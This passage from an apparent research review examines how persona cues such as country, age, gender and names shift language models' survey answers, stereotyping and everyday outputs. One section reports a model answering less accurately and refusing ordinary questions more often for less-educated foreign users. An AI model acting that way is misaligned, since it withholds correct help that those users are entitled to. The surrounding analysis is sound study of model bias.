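| Country only | 95.7% | 81.4% |
| Country and either age or gender | 88.1% | 63.7% |
| Country, age and gender | 84.9% | 57.3% |

The first row uses only one pair of personas in each language, so its exact values are uncertain. The other rows average five and six pairs, and the percentage falls at each step in both languages. The Saudi and American personas had the same ages and genders, so a different mix of people can't explain the decline.

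Malik and colleagues' results mostly agree. When users stated their age and gender as well as their culture, the average effect of culture on exploration fell from 0.40 to 0.26 in Llama, from 0.51 to 0.26 in GPT-4o mini and from 0.53 to 0.24 in DeepSeek. In Gemini it rose from 0.10 to 0.24, while the effect of age fell from 0.31 to 0.08. With all three cues, the effect of culture was about three to six times that of age in all four models. A ranking of cues tested one at a time may therefore not hold when a prompt combines them.

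Adding ages and genders can also change how often a model allows the preference. In a separate test, Borah and colleagues removed the ages and genders from PACT prompts but kept the countries. Llama allowed the preference in 78.2% of cases without ages and genders and in 74.1% with them, while OLMo's rate rose from 21.1% without them to 24.6% with them. The effect was largest when only the receiver wanted the exception. In those cases, adding both people's ages and genders lowered Llama's rate by 7.8 percentage points and raised OLMo's by 5.2.

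*ACE-Align* (2026), which proposes a training method for cultural values, also describes unstable behaviour as personas gain or lose detail. It attributes this to approaches that treat everyone in a cultural group as alike. Two simulated surveys of the same countries can therefore find national differences of different sizes just because one described its respondents more fully.

### How much countries differ in people

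Real people's values vary far more within countries than between them. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

If values follow a normal distribution and 20% of their variance lies between countries, the averages of two randomly chosen countries would differ by about half of the standard deviation of all individuals. That is a substantial difference, but two people from different countries would differ by only about 12% more, on average, than two people from the same country, since 1/√0.8 is about 1.12.

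Fischer and Schwartz (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Whence differences in value priorities?* using three large data sets: one questionnaire given to students and teachers in 67 countries, another given to representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Value Survey in 62 countries. People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most, and Fischer and Schwartz rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Most people everywhere considered values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence important.

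Conformity was the exception, the only kind of value whose pattern suggested that members of a culture may share it. PACT's questions are about whether to conform to a custom or follow a preference, so its country effect may be larger than a study of other values would find. Its situations also differ between countries, which is another reason the effect may be larger.

Age and gender need not outweigh country, because most of the 80% could be differences between people of the same age and gender, such as two sisters who disagree about religion. The 80% is only an upper limit on what age and gender can explain within countries. The large variation within countries therefore does not by itself make JEV's large age effect more realistic than PACT's small one.

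## Whether the shifts match real people or national stereotypes

Researchers and companies use prompts that state only a person's country, gender and age group to produce simulated respondents, whose answers stand in for those of survey participants. This practice is also called silicon sampling. Two sisters who disagree about religion can get the same prompt. Simulated answers have to meet two standards, aggregate recovery (how well simulated country averages match real ones) and individual recovery (how well simulated answers match those of particular people within one country).

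A model can do perfectly on the first and fail completely on the second. For example, four people in each of two countries might rate their trust in the police from 0 to 10, and a model might then answer as each of them.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, real | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Country A, simulated | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Country B, real | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
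| Country B, simulated | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The model matches each country's average and spread of answers exactly, because the real and simulated rows contain the same four numbers. Yet it is wrong about all eight people, and within each country the correlation between real and simulated answers is zero. Across all eight people the correlation is 0.62, purely because people in country A are more trusting. A study that reports only this pooled figure makes the model appear to predict individuals' answers when it has only captured the difference between the countries.

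### What a country's name contributes

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, measured both kinds of recovery on the same people. The human answers came from 30 countries in the latest available round of the European Social Survey. The 42 questions covered topics from trust in the police to health, immigration and adoption by same-sex couples. Wang drew 685 respondents from each country and had two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer as each of them. The most detailed descriptions gave the models 20 facts about a respondent, including education, income and political orientation.

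For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the 30 simulated country averages and the 30 real ones. The table gives Qwen's median correlation across the 42 questions.

| What the prompt stated | Median correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |

Without a country's name, the simulated averages were unrelated to the real ones. Adding the name raised the correlation to 0.52, and the name alone produced an equally high correlation. The full description produced a slightly lower one.

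Wang tested whether the specific country named matters by putting a wrong country in every respondent's long description and leaving the rest unchanged, so a Finn might be said to live in Hungary. On the 29 questions without a reversed scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The correlation without a name was that high because the other facts in the description partly reveal the country. Using only those facts, a simple classifier picked the right country 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

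Wang concludes that the country name works as a "country-level assumption", a single expectation that details about the person do not revise. The wrong-country test only partly supports this. If the name alone determined the answers, the mislabelled respondents should have matched the countries on their labels. They matched those countries only about 0.01 better than their real ones, so the rest of the description must still have had some influence.

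Qwen ranked countries most accurately on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80. Wedgwood and colleagues found that newer models predicted institutional trust poorly, but their countries included India and China, and they measured how far the answers were from the survey. Wang's correlations measure only whether European countries are in the right order, so the two findings may not conflict. Wang suggests that models reproduce what people say publicly about a country, and people write a lot about which European institutions work well. Qwen did badly on the questions about health, household income and safety after dark, which would fit this explanation, but those questions also shared a technical problem that could account for the poor results.

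### Countries in reverse order

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen's ranking of the countries correlated negatively with the ranking from real people's answers. Random guessing would give a correlation around zero. The strongest negative correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and it was as strong as the highest positive correlation on any question.

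Ten of the 11 questions used reversed scales, such as one where 1 meant strong agreement and 5 meant strong disagreement. Survey participants see a card that explains the numbers, but for most questions Wang's prompt gave only a range such as "1-5". If Qwen treated 5 as strong agreement, it would give its highest numbers to the most tolerant countries, whose real averages are the lowest.

Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by naming the two ends of the scale in words. In the main comparison, mentioning the country then improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions, where it had previously made the ranking worse. It also improved the ranking on every question with an ordinary scale. Llama showed the same pattern. With the full description, Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions rose from 0.32 to 0.65.

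A missing label can therefore make an accurate picture of Europe look completely wrong. It also affects comparisons between studies, because two researchers could ask the same model the same question and get opposite country rankings.

### An average of the neighbours

Wang also estimated each country's averages without a language model, by taking the mean of the other countries in its region. A second estimate combined region with gross domestic product (GDP) per person. The error in the last column is on a scale from 0 to 1.

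| Method | Median correlation of country averages | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with all 20 facts | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and GDP per person | 0.62 | 0.052 |

The neighbours' average came closer to the real figures than Qwen did on 41 of the 42 questions. Its lead in ranking is less certain, since the prompt with only a country's name reached 0.52 and the unlabelled scales hurt the model's performance. But no version of the prompt was as accurate as the neighbours' average on levels. Qwen's answers were too high on average for all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points for Finland and 1.40 for Bulgaria, and its country averages were only 28% as spread out as the real ones.

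The neighbours' average requires survey data from the neighbouring countries, which a researcher may not have. Wang accepts that a model could be useful for a first, rough ranking when that data is missing, provided models have done well on the topic elsewhere. When the neighbours have been surveyed, their average estimates a country's levels better than these two models do, even though it crudely assumes, for example, that Danes answer like Swedes and Norwegians.

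### How much of the individual comes through

Within countries, the median correlation between real and simulated answers was at most 0.028. An ordinary regression on five facts (age, gender, years of education, income and left–right position) reached 0.210. Asking Qwen to predict a described person's answer, rather than giving it a persona, made no detectable difference within countries, although it worked better for countries in newer models.

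The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to the survey's own answers, but even its correlation of 0.210 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. Most of what makes one German answer differently from another isn't in these five facts. The models' correlation of 0.028 accounts for less than 0.1%, so they missed most of what the five facts could predict. When Wang repeated a set of simulations, 95% of the variation within countries was random, so a simulated German who trusted the courts more than another could easily trust them less in the next run.

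The unlabelled scales also explain part of this failure. On the 22 questions where Wang labelled the ends of the scale, Qwen's median correlation within countries rose from 0.010 to 0.079.

A much larger study seems to give more favourable results. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a virtual version of the Global Preference Survey, which measured people's patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfairness. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each simulated about 70,000 of the survey's participants in 74 countries. The prompts stated each participant's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability at maths. Most prompts were in the local language, but GPT-4o mini also completed the whole survey in English, making eight simulations in all.

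Across all simulations and preferences, 84.6% of the correlations within countries were positive. Chance alone would produce 50%, so the models captured some differences between individuals. But the correlations could still be very weak. Most countries had about 1,000 participants, which gives a correlation a standard error of about 0.03, so even a true correlation of 0.03 would come out positive about 83% of the time.

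The study reports the sizes as regression slopes. A slope of 0.09 means that when a person's simulated score is one unit higher, their real survey score is 0.09 units higher on average. The slopes in the table come from comparing people only with others in their own country.

| Preference | Positive correlations within countries | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 98.7% | 0.208 |
| Patience | 97.3% | 0.091 |
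| Altruism | 92.5% | 0.082 |
| Punishing unfairness | 85.3% | 0.104 |
| Returning favours | 83.3% | 0.061 |
| Trust | 50.7% | 0.003 |

The average slope is 0.092. If the simulated and real scores are about equally spread out, the slope is also the correlation, and 0.092 would account for less than 1% of the differences between people. By the same measure, the models did best on risk-taking, at about 4%, and recovered practically nothing for trust. There was plenty of individual variation to recover, since *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, a working paper on the original survey, reports that preferences vary even more between individuals than between countries.

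These results are much closer to Wang's than the figure of 84.6% suggests. The Global Preference Survey's rating questions label both ends of the scale, so the fairest comparison is with Wang's figure for labelled scales, 0.079. Despite using different models, questions and countries, both sets of results show a real but very weak link between the models' answers and the individual. Almost all of that link comes from the basic facts in the prompt, since the average slope fell to 0.014 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and maths ability.

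The two studies do disagree about countries. Wang's models recovered far more about countries than about individuals, but the virtual survey matched real data less well for countries than for individuals. People in richer countries tend to be more patient, and the real correlation between patience and GDP per person is 0.63, but in the simulations it ranged from −0.29 to 0.29. The best model, GPT-4o, reproduced 13 of 35 published findings about countries.

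The topics may explain some of this. Anyone who reads about Finland will learn that Finns trust their police, but probably not how long they would wait for a larger sum of money. The tests also differ, because a finding counted as reproduced only if its correlation had the right sign and was statistically significant. Language may matter too. GPT-4o mini reproduced seven of the 35 findings in English but only one in local languages. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn similarly found that adding the local language made differences between countries less realistic. However, a programming error discarded some answers of zero in the local-language run only, so language may not fully explain the gap between the two runs.

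### Whether more personal detail helps

In Wang's tests, giving more detail about each person did not help distinguish similar people, such as two sisters. Adding political views or social and economic facts to the country, age and gender made the country rankings worse, and recovery of individuals stayed near zero with every description. Stating a person's household income even led to worse answers about income. The model may have misread the scale, choosing a high number for a prosperous persona on a question where high numbers mean hardship.

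*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested how well five small open models could use facts about a person to predict how that person would rate a text's toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, or which emotion the text expressed. The datasets recorded five to nine facts about each person, and the study tried every combination of them. Agreement with the real ratings usually peaked with one to three facts, and it was lower with the full set.

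On toxicity, Mistral did best when the description gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ, which raised its agreement from 0.276 with no description to 0.323 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On politeness, four of the five models did best with no description, and stating the rater's race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. Stating age made Mistral 12.9 percentage points more accurate at identifying emotions, but every description made Gemma worse at the same task.

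Small sets of facts have an advantage over the full set when only the best result for each size is compared. Eight facts can form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, so the best pair has many more chances to score well by luck. This can't explain the whole pattern, because there are 70 ways to choose four facts, more than for any other number, yet no model did best on toxicity with four.

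*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) suggests that giving a model facts about a person should help more when those facts explain more of how people really answer. In ten datasets of people's ratings of texts, such facts explained about a tenth of the variation or less. They explained 72% of the variation in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, though there they included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. The more these facts explained people's answers to a survey question, the better the models predicted them. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, captured 81% of the variation that a regression trained on the real answers could.

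A model can therefore simulate individuals fairly well when the prompt contains facts that nearly determine the answer, as party loyalty does for an American's vote. Age, gender and country do not predict answers to most questions about values that closely, and rewording the prompt cannot supply the missing information.

Choosing facts by their general importance may not be enough, though. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the facts that mattered most for people's ratings did not reliably help the models. This finding and Hu and Collier's can both be true, because Hu and Collier compared whole questions, some of which were easier to predict from a person's background than others, while Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared facts within a single task.

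In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) built personas from five facts chosen separately for each question, including people's other attitudes and behaviour. They tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four surveys from the United States and Germany, using the ten questions from each survey on which people disagreed most and the ten on which they disagreed least. On average, personas brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one however the researchers chose the facts, and did better on the divisive questions. Without personas, the models did better where people mostly agreed.

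This is the best evidence for detailed personas, but it applies to populations, because Fröhling and colleagues compared only the overall distributions of answers. As in the example of the two countries, those distributions can match perfectly even when the answer for every person is wrong. Varied personas tend to produce varied answers, and on a divisive question this alone can improve the distribution, even if the model assigns conservative answers to liberal personas.

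The best way to choose the facts was to pick those that correlated most strongly with the answers to the target question. This worked better than asking the model which facts were relevant, but a researcher can calculate those correlations only after asking real people that question or a very similar one.

### Stereotypes and sensible guesses

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models match people better on average by making them more alike. They gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 WVS respondents, with age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and asked 55 questions. They measured alignment as the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers across all the questions. Profiles improved alignment in five of the models. The correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.605 in Llama 3.1 70B but only from 0.584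 to 0.613 in GPT-5.1.

These correlations are far higher than Wang's because they are calculated across questions rather than across people answering the same question. Almost everyone gives higher numbers on some questions than on others, so a model can score well without any information about the person. GPT-5.1 reached a correlation of 0.584 before it received a profile.

Zhong and colleagues then checked whether each person's simulated answers were closer than their real answers to their demographic group's median answer to each question. This was true for 80.8% of people with GPT-5.1 and 83.2% with Qwen2.5-72B. It would be true about half the time if another real member of the group answered instead of the model.

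That is good evidence that the models treat members of a group as too similar, but not that they have a false picture of the group. The best guess at a stranger's answers from six facts is close to the group's centre. A perfect forecaster who knew only those facts would predict the central answers for everyone and score almost 100% on this test.

Exaggerated differences between groups are a clearer sign of stereotyping, and Zhong and colleagues also found them in five of the seven models. In the real Global Preference Survey, women were slightly more altruistic than men, by 0.10 units. In the virtual version, the gap was 0.42 units for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For trust, the real gap was 0.07 units and GPT-4o's was 0.35. All eight simulations exaggerated the gap in altruism, and seven exaggerated the one in trust. The simulations at least got the direction right, unlike the models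 in PACT, which predicted that locals would conform most strictly, while people said they would conform most when abroad.

An exaggerated difference does not show where a model's picture of a group comes from. According to Wang's 2026 paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) found that stating an identity in the prompt makes a model portray a group's members as too alike, and that the answers can resemble what outsiders say about the group rather than what its members say about themselves. If the same is true of nationality, an answer "as a Jordanian" may reflect what foreigners write about Jordan.

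People make this kind of mistake too. Wang cites research in 49 cultures where people agreed on national characters that didn't match the average personalities in those countries. But an accurate stereotype produces the same country averages as real knowledge would, and Wang acknowledges that none of the European tests can distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would take questions on which a group's reputation conflicts with its survey answers, such as loneliness in old age. On that topic, Mistral's answers matched the stereotype, while DeepSeek's matched the survey.

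Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with simulated chats about careers or investments, in which the same facts came up gradually. This made GPT-5.1's answers less typical of the group, but not more like the person's own. The share of people whom the model pulled towards the group's centre fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, and its alignment with the individuals also fell, to 0.539 after career chats and 0.574 after investment chats. Both scores were lower than when the model had no information about the person.

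### Respondents who resemble nobody

A simulated population can also combine answers in ways that few real people do, even if it contains the right share of churchgoers and the right share of people who accept divorce. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this using two surveys of US residents, the WVS and the American National Election Studies. They treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one.

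Their coverage gap concentrates on people who are hard to match:

coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest simulated person) ÷ (95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person)

A fresh sample of real people scores 1, and higher values mean that some kinds of people are missing from the simulation. Each comparison used 100 real and 100 simulated people who shared characteristics such as age and sex.

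| Source of the simulated people | WVS | Election study |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of the answers and the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real answers to that question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

The third row describes people whose views are unrelated, so an opponent of abortion is as likely as anyone else to be an atheist. All six language models covered the real population less well than these random mixtures did. The comparison favours the two statistical methods because they used the answers of the same people they had to match. Kumagae and Kaneko treat them as reference points rather than competing methods.

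When the researchers corrected the models' answers so that each question had the right distribution, the gap shrank to 1.13–1.15 on the WVS and 1.18–1.23 on the election study. The corrected answers did better than the random mixtures, so they fit together somewhat as a real person's do, but they did worse than the simple statistical model. Without the correction, the more capable GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as the random mixtures on the election study.

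The people Llama 3.3 70B simulated too often gave common combinations of answers, which is the flattening that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson describe. In the election study, GPT-5.4 nano and two other models simulated some people whose answers were unusually far from those of any real respondent.

All the respondents lived in the United States, where people's answers are close to most models' defaults, so unfamiliarity with a distant culture can't be the reason. Simulating more people didn't solve the problem either. Kumagae and Kaneko tested three models with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, and the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, while the random mixtures had reached 1.00.

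## Whether questionnaire shifts carry over to ordinary tasks

People rarely give chatbots surveys and more often ask them to write a script, suggest a present or help with homework. Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in everyday use. For example, naming Kenya in a prompt might bring a model's survey answers closer to Kenyans' but leave its stories about Nairobi unchanged, or change them in the wrong direction.

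### Asking who cooks and writing about a cook

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, directly compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior on ordinary tasks. They first asked 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually fills each of 22 roles in their country, from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The roles were twelve occupations, such as engineer and hairdresser, and ten household tasks, such as shopping for groceries. The researchers recruited people through Facebook advertisements, and only 30 of them were American. Even so, the American answers correlated 0.95 with official employment statistics. The Indian answers correlated 0.89 with official statistics for five formal occupations, but only 0.42 for all twelve.

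Eight models then answered the same question about a named country and, in a separate task, wrote a script or other piece of media featuring, for example, an Indian person working as a doctor. The prompts for the writing task did not mention gender. Each piece scored −2 for a male main character, +2 for a female one, and 0 if the gender was unclear or there was no single main character.

When asked directly, the five general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout, gave answers that correlated 0.81 on average with the survey. Across all eight models, scores for the generated media were 0.72 points further towards men than scores for direct answers. If −2 means all men and +2 all women, that is a difference of 18 percentage points. The table shows the scores converted this way, with the largest gaps first.

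| Country and prompt language | Men's share when asked | Men's share in media | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% | −0.64 |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% | −0.44 |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% | −0.30 |
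| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% | −0.23 |

Only the first three gaps stayed significant after a correction for eight tests. A developer testing these models only in English would have missed most of the problem.

The prompts may account for some of the differences between languages. The media prompts were entirely in the local language, but the direct questions put a local-language role inside an English sentence, so the first three gaps reflect a change of language as well as a change of task. The Hindi prompt that Kazemi and colleagues print uses a grammatically masculine word for "person". Grammatical gender can't be the whole explanation, because Yoruba has none and its gap is nearly as large. The paper's Hausa example asks for "some Nigerians", and a script about a group scores 0, which could hide a lean towards men.

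In the English results, the share of men in the media is 51.3% for all four countries, and separate sets of scripts would be unlikely to match so exactly. The figure may combine the scripts for all four nationalities. If so, it can't show whether naming Kenya instead of India changed anything.

Compared with the models' own direct answers, the scripts moved towards men for 15 roles and towards women for seven, and these shifts did not simply exaggerate stereotypes. Cooks moved towards men, from +1.16 to −0.94, though the Yoruba prompt confused cooks with police officers. The score for legislators, which was −1.44 in the direct answers, moved towards women to −0.66.

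The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Direct answers could take five values, and the media only three. When Kazemi and colleagues reduced both to three, the gap shrank to −0.54 and was only borderline significant. When other programs scored the direct answers, the gap ranged from −0.42 to −0.58. All of these gaps point towards men, so the direction is more certain than the size.

Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models learned the pattern from films and television, where about three-quarters of characters are male. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model whose extra training came mostly from conversations with pregnant women and new mothers, supports the idea that training material matters. It moved 0.26 points towards women, while a Nigerian model built from the same base moved 0.75 points towards men.

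Instructions did not fix the problem. Telling GPT-5.1 not to default to a male main character lowered the correlation between the media it generated and the local surveys from 0.45 to −0.09, because it put too many women in the wrong roles. Asking it to match the real demographics of the role did not reliably help either, although its direct answers show that it roughly knew them.

### From general values to particular situations

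A model might carry values over to new tasks better than it carries over facts, such as who usually cooks. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* with Re3Culture, a dataset from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person completed the VSM 2013 and a 21-item questionnaire on ten basic values, such as conformity, security and self-direction. They then chose questions about situations they considered realistic and important in their culture. One was whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered most and wrote an answer.

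Even for people, the questionnaire was a poor guide to these rankings. When two values differed in importance in a particular answer, their order matched the person's questionnaire about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The topic seems to matter a great deal. Participants put conformity above self-direction on questions about law and rights, but far below it on choices about their own lives.

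The 53% figure probably understates the connection, because people usually chose about three values per question and a language model then sorted these into the ten categories, which adds errors. Still, a model whose questionnaire answers don't predict its advice may not be unusual.

Yao and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 with three kinds of instruction:

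- The default instruction asked for the model's own judgment, without any culture or persona.
- Cultural role-play asked for values widely shared in a named culture today.
- Demographic role-play asked the model to answer as one person from that culture with a given profile.

Both kinds of role-play generally brought the models' questionnaire answers closer to those of the surveyed people, though the answers of small random samples of real people were closer still. Neither kind did this consistently on the situated questions. An improvement on the VSM is therefore weak evidence that a model will weigh values as Japanese or Korean people do when someone asks for advice.

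The gain on questionnaires may not come from the role alone, because the default answers were in English while the role-play answers, except those for Singapore, were in the local language. The situated test is closer to an ordinary conversation than the VSM is, but it compares the values that models selected from a list, not the advice they wrote.

Scoring the advice itself would be hard, because the same advice can rest on different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared most about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order. A language model rated 95.3% of people's answers as consistent with the values they had ranked, and it still rated 84.5% as consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values.

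### Names, hobbies and food

In all of these tests, the prompt states the country or asks for a role. Real users often reveal their background without meaning to, for example through a name that they type, that appears on a CV, or that the app has stored from an earlier conversation. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied how models adapt their replies when a prompt contains a name. The models made substantial assumptions about the user's culture for names from many parts of the world. These assumptions can be wrong, and they treat people with similar names as if they shared one identity.

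Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested three small models with less obvious cues. In some simulated conversations, the user did not describe themselves but mentioned six things stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian people, beer for men or going to the mall for teenagers. In others, the user mentioned neutral things such as bread.

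The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the user's presumed group from the model's internal activity. The probe identified Gemma 2 9B's user as Asian 7.4% of the time after neutral conversations and 98.8% of the time after conversations with stereotypically Asian content. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes about women, men and teenagers also had significant effects in both models.

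As with the generated media, direct questions and writing tasks gave different results. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

A probe can detect information inside a model that does not affect its replies, so the written replies are stronger evidence. They changed for fewer groups. The clearest case was gender in Gemma. When users stated their gender at the start and then mentioned hobbies or drinks associated with another gender, the share of replies that mentioned the wrong gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points, depending on the genders involved.

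These models are old and small, and the study covered race, age, gender and social status but not country. Newer evidence on writing and advice comes from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), which compared six ways of conveying who a user is, across seven models and four tasks. The cues generally had similar effects, but they varied enough to change conclusions about which groups a model treats differently. Testing a model with "I am Japanese" may therefore not show how it responds when it is given only a Japanese name.

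### When the user's background changes the facts

A reply can also become less accurate. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions with right answers. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now outdated. The table shows Claude's accuracy on 1,000 school science questions, which was 95.6% with no biography.

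| User's education | American user | Iranian user |
|---|---|---|
| High | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Low | 91.7% | 69.3% |

The country made almost no difference for highly educated users, but a 22-point difference for less educated users. The researchers matched the biographies closely between education levels but not between countries, so some of the 22 points may come from other details. GPT-4 scored between 95.4% and 96.2% for all four users. Llama did much worse with any of these biographies, but its scores showed no consistent pattern by country.

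In other tests, Claude declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions when given a biography of a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. For instance, it refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do, but answered the same question when given no biography.

Some of Claude's replies suggest that it made a simpler mistake and treated the description of the user as a persona to adopt. When a user from a Russian village asked about investing, Claude replied in broken English that people in its own village didn't worry about such things, instead of answering the question.

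### A gift for the boss

Suppose a user named Haruka Tanaka asks in English what to bring to dinner at a new boss's home, and the app sends the user's stored name with the question. The reply might suggest flowers or chocolates, or it might suggest a matcha set and explain how to present a gift with both hands.

Someone called Haruka Tanaka probably has Japanese ancestry, but the right gift depends mainly on the host and where the dinner is. Haruka may live in Osaka, or may have grown up in São Paulo and be visiting a Brazilian boss. Names like Jun and Yu occur in China, Japan and Korea, so even the ancestry is a guess.

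If 40 of every 100 such users have a host who follows Japanese customs, always giving Japanese advice suits 40 people and misleads 60, while ignoring the name leaves 40 without something they needed to know. A general reply could add that sets of four are best avoided if the host is Japanese, because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". This helps the 40 and gives the other 60 one unnecessary sentence. The model could also ask where the dinner is.

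Adapting is useful here because customs differ and the host may notice a mistake. It becomes stereotyping when the model uses the name to decide what Haruka likes, or sticks to a guess after learning that the guess was wrong. The distinction also affects which human data a model should match. Yao and colleagues found that simulated answers were usually closer to what people believed their community expected than to what they personally valued. Matching community expectations is fine for etiquette advice, where the host's expectations matter, but not for guessing Haruka's own taste.

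Changing only the name, say to Emma Clark, would show whether it affects the reply, but not whether the effect is useful. A better test also states where the dinner is and the boss's nationality. Advice about Japanese customs should disappear if Haruka mentions that the dinner is in Toronto with a Canadian boss, and appear if Emma mentions that it is in Osaka with a Japanese boss. A model that passes both tests is responding to the situation. If it still offers Haruka the matcha set in Toronto, it is responding to the name.

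These tests can't show whether people with Japanese names want the extra sentence when they have given no other details. Researchers would have to ask such people to compare replies to their own real requests, without revealing which reply used the name. They would also have to ask them to explain their choice, because people prefer replies for many reasons. Yao and colleagues examined feedback from an existing collection of chatbot conversations about values and controversial topics, and found that 55.7% of it mentioned helpfulness and only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the user's values. The researchers would also need to know where each person lives, since an average over everyone called Tanaka could hide that the advice pleased people in Osaka and annoyed those in São Paulo.

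## Telling a country effect from noise

If a chatbot's reply changes when Haruka Tanaka becomes Emma Clark, the name may not be the reason, because the reply might have changed anyway. Three things besides a country cue can alter a model's answer to a survey question:

- Repeated sampling: the same prompt can produce different answers on different calls.
- Rewording: "an average human being" and "a typical person" mean the same thing but can lead to different answers.
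- Answer format: the order of the options, the number of options, or a request for a number instead of words can all matter.

A country effect has to be distinguishable from all three sources of noise. Variation between repeated runs is the easiest to deal with, because averaging many runs removes most of it. But repeating a prompt doesn't show how the answers would change if the prompt were slightly different. Asseri and Asseri got almost the same answers whenever they repeated a JEV prompt (an intraclass correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical), so their eight formulations of the request were much more informative than the repeats.

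### How far wording moves the default answers

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much sampling and rewording change models' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They tested twelve models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to open models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote 30 versions of the instruction by combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also sent one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. No prompt named a country, so the study measured the stability of the default answers but not of a country effect.

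For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a spread of 0.4 across seeds and 0.8 across wordings, and the average answers of the twelve models have a spread of 1.0. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 1.0 = 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad treat anything above 1 as too noisy for a single reading to tell the model apart from the others.

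The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Another three cases had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The median was 0.87, and the highest value, 5.56, came from AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, on the question about abortion. Newer or larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, GPT-4o mini's on two, and the small Qwen2.5-3B's on none.

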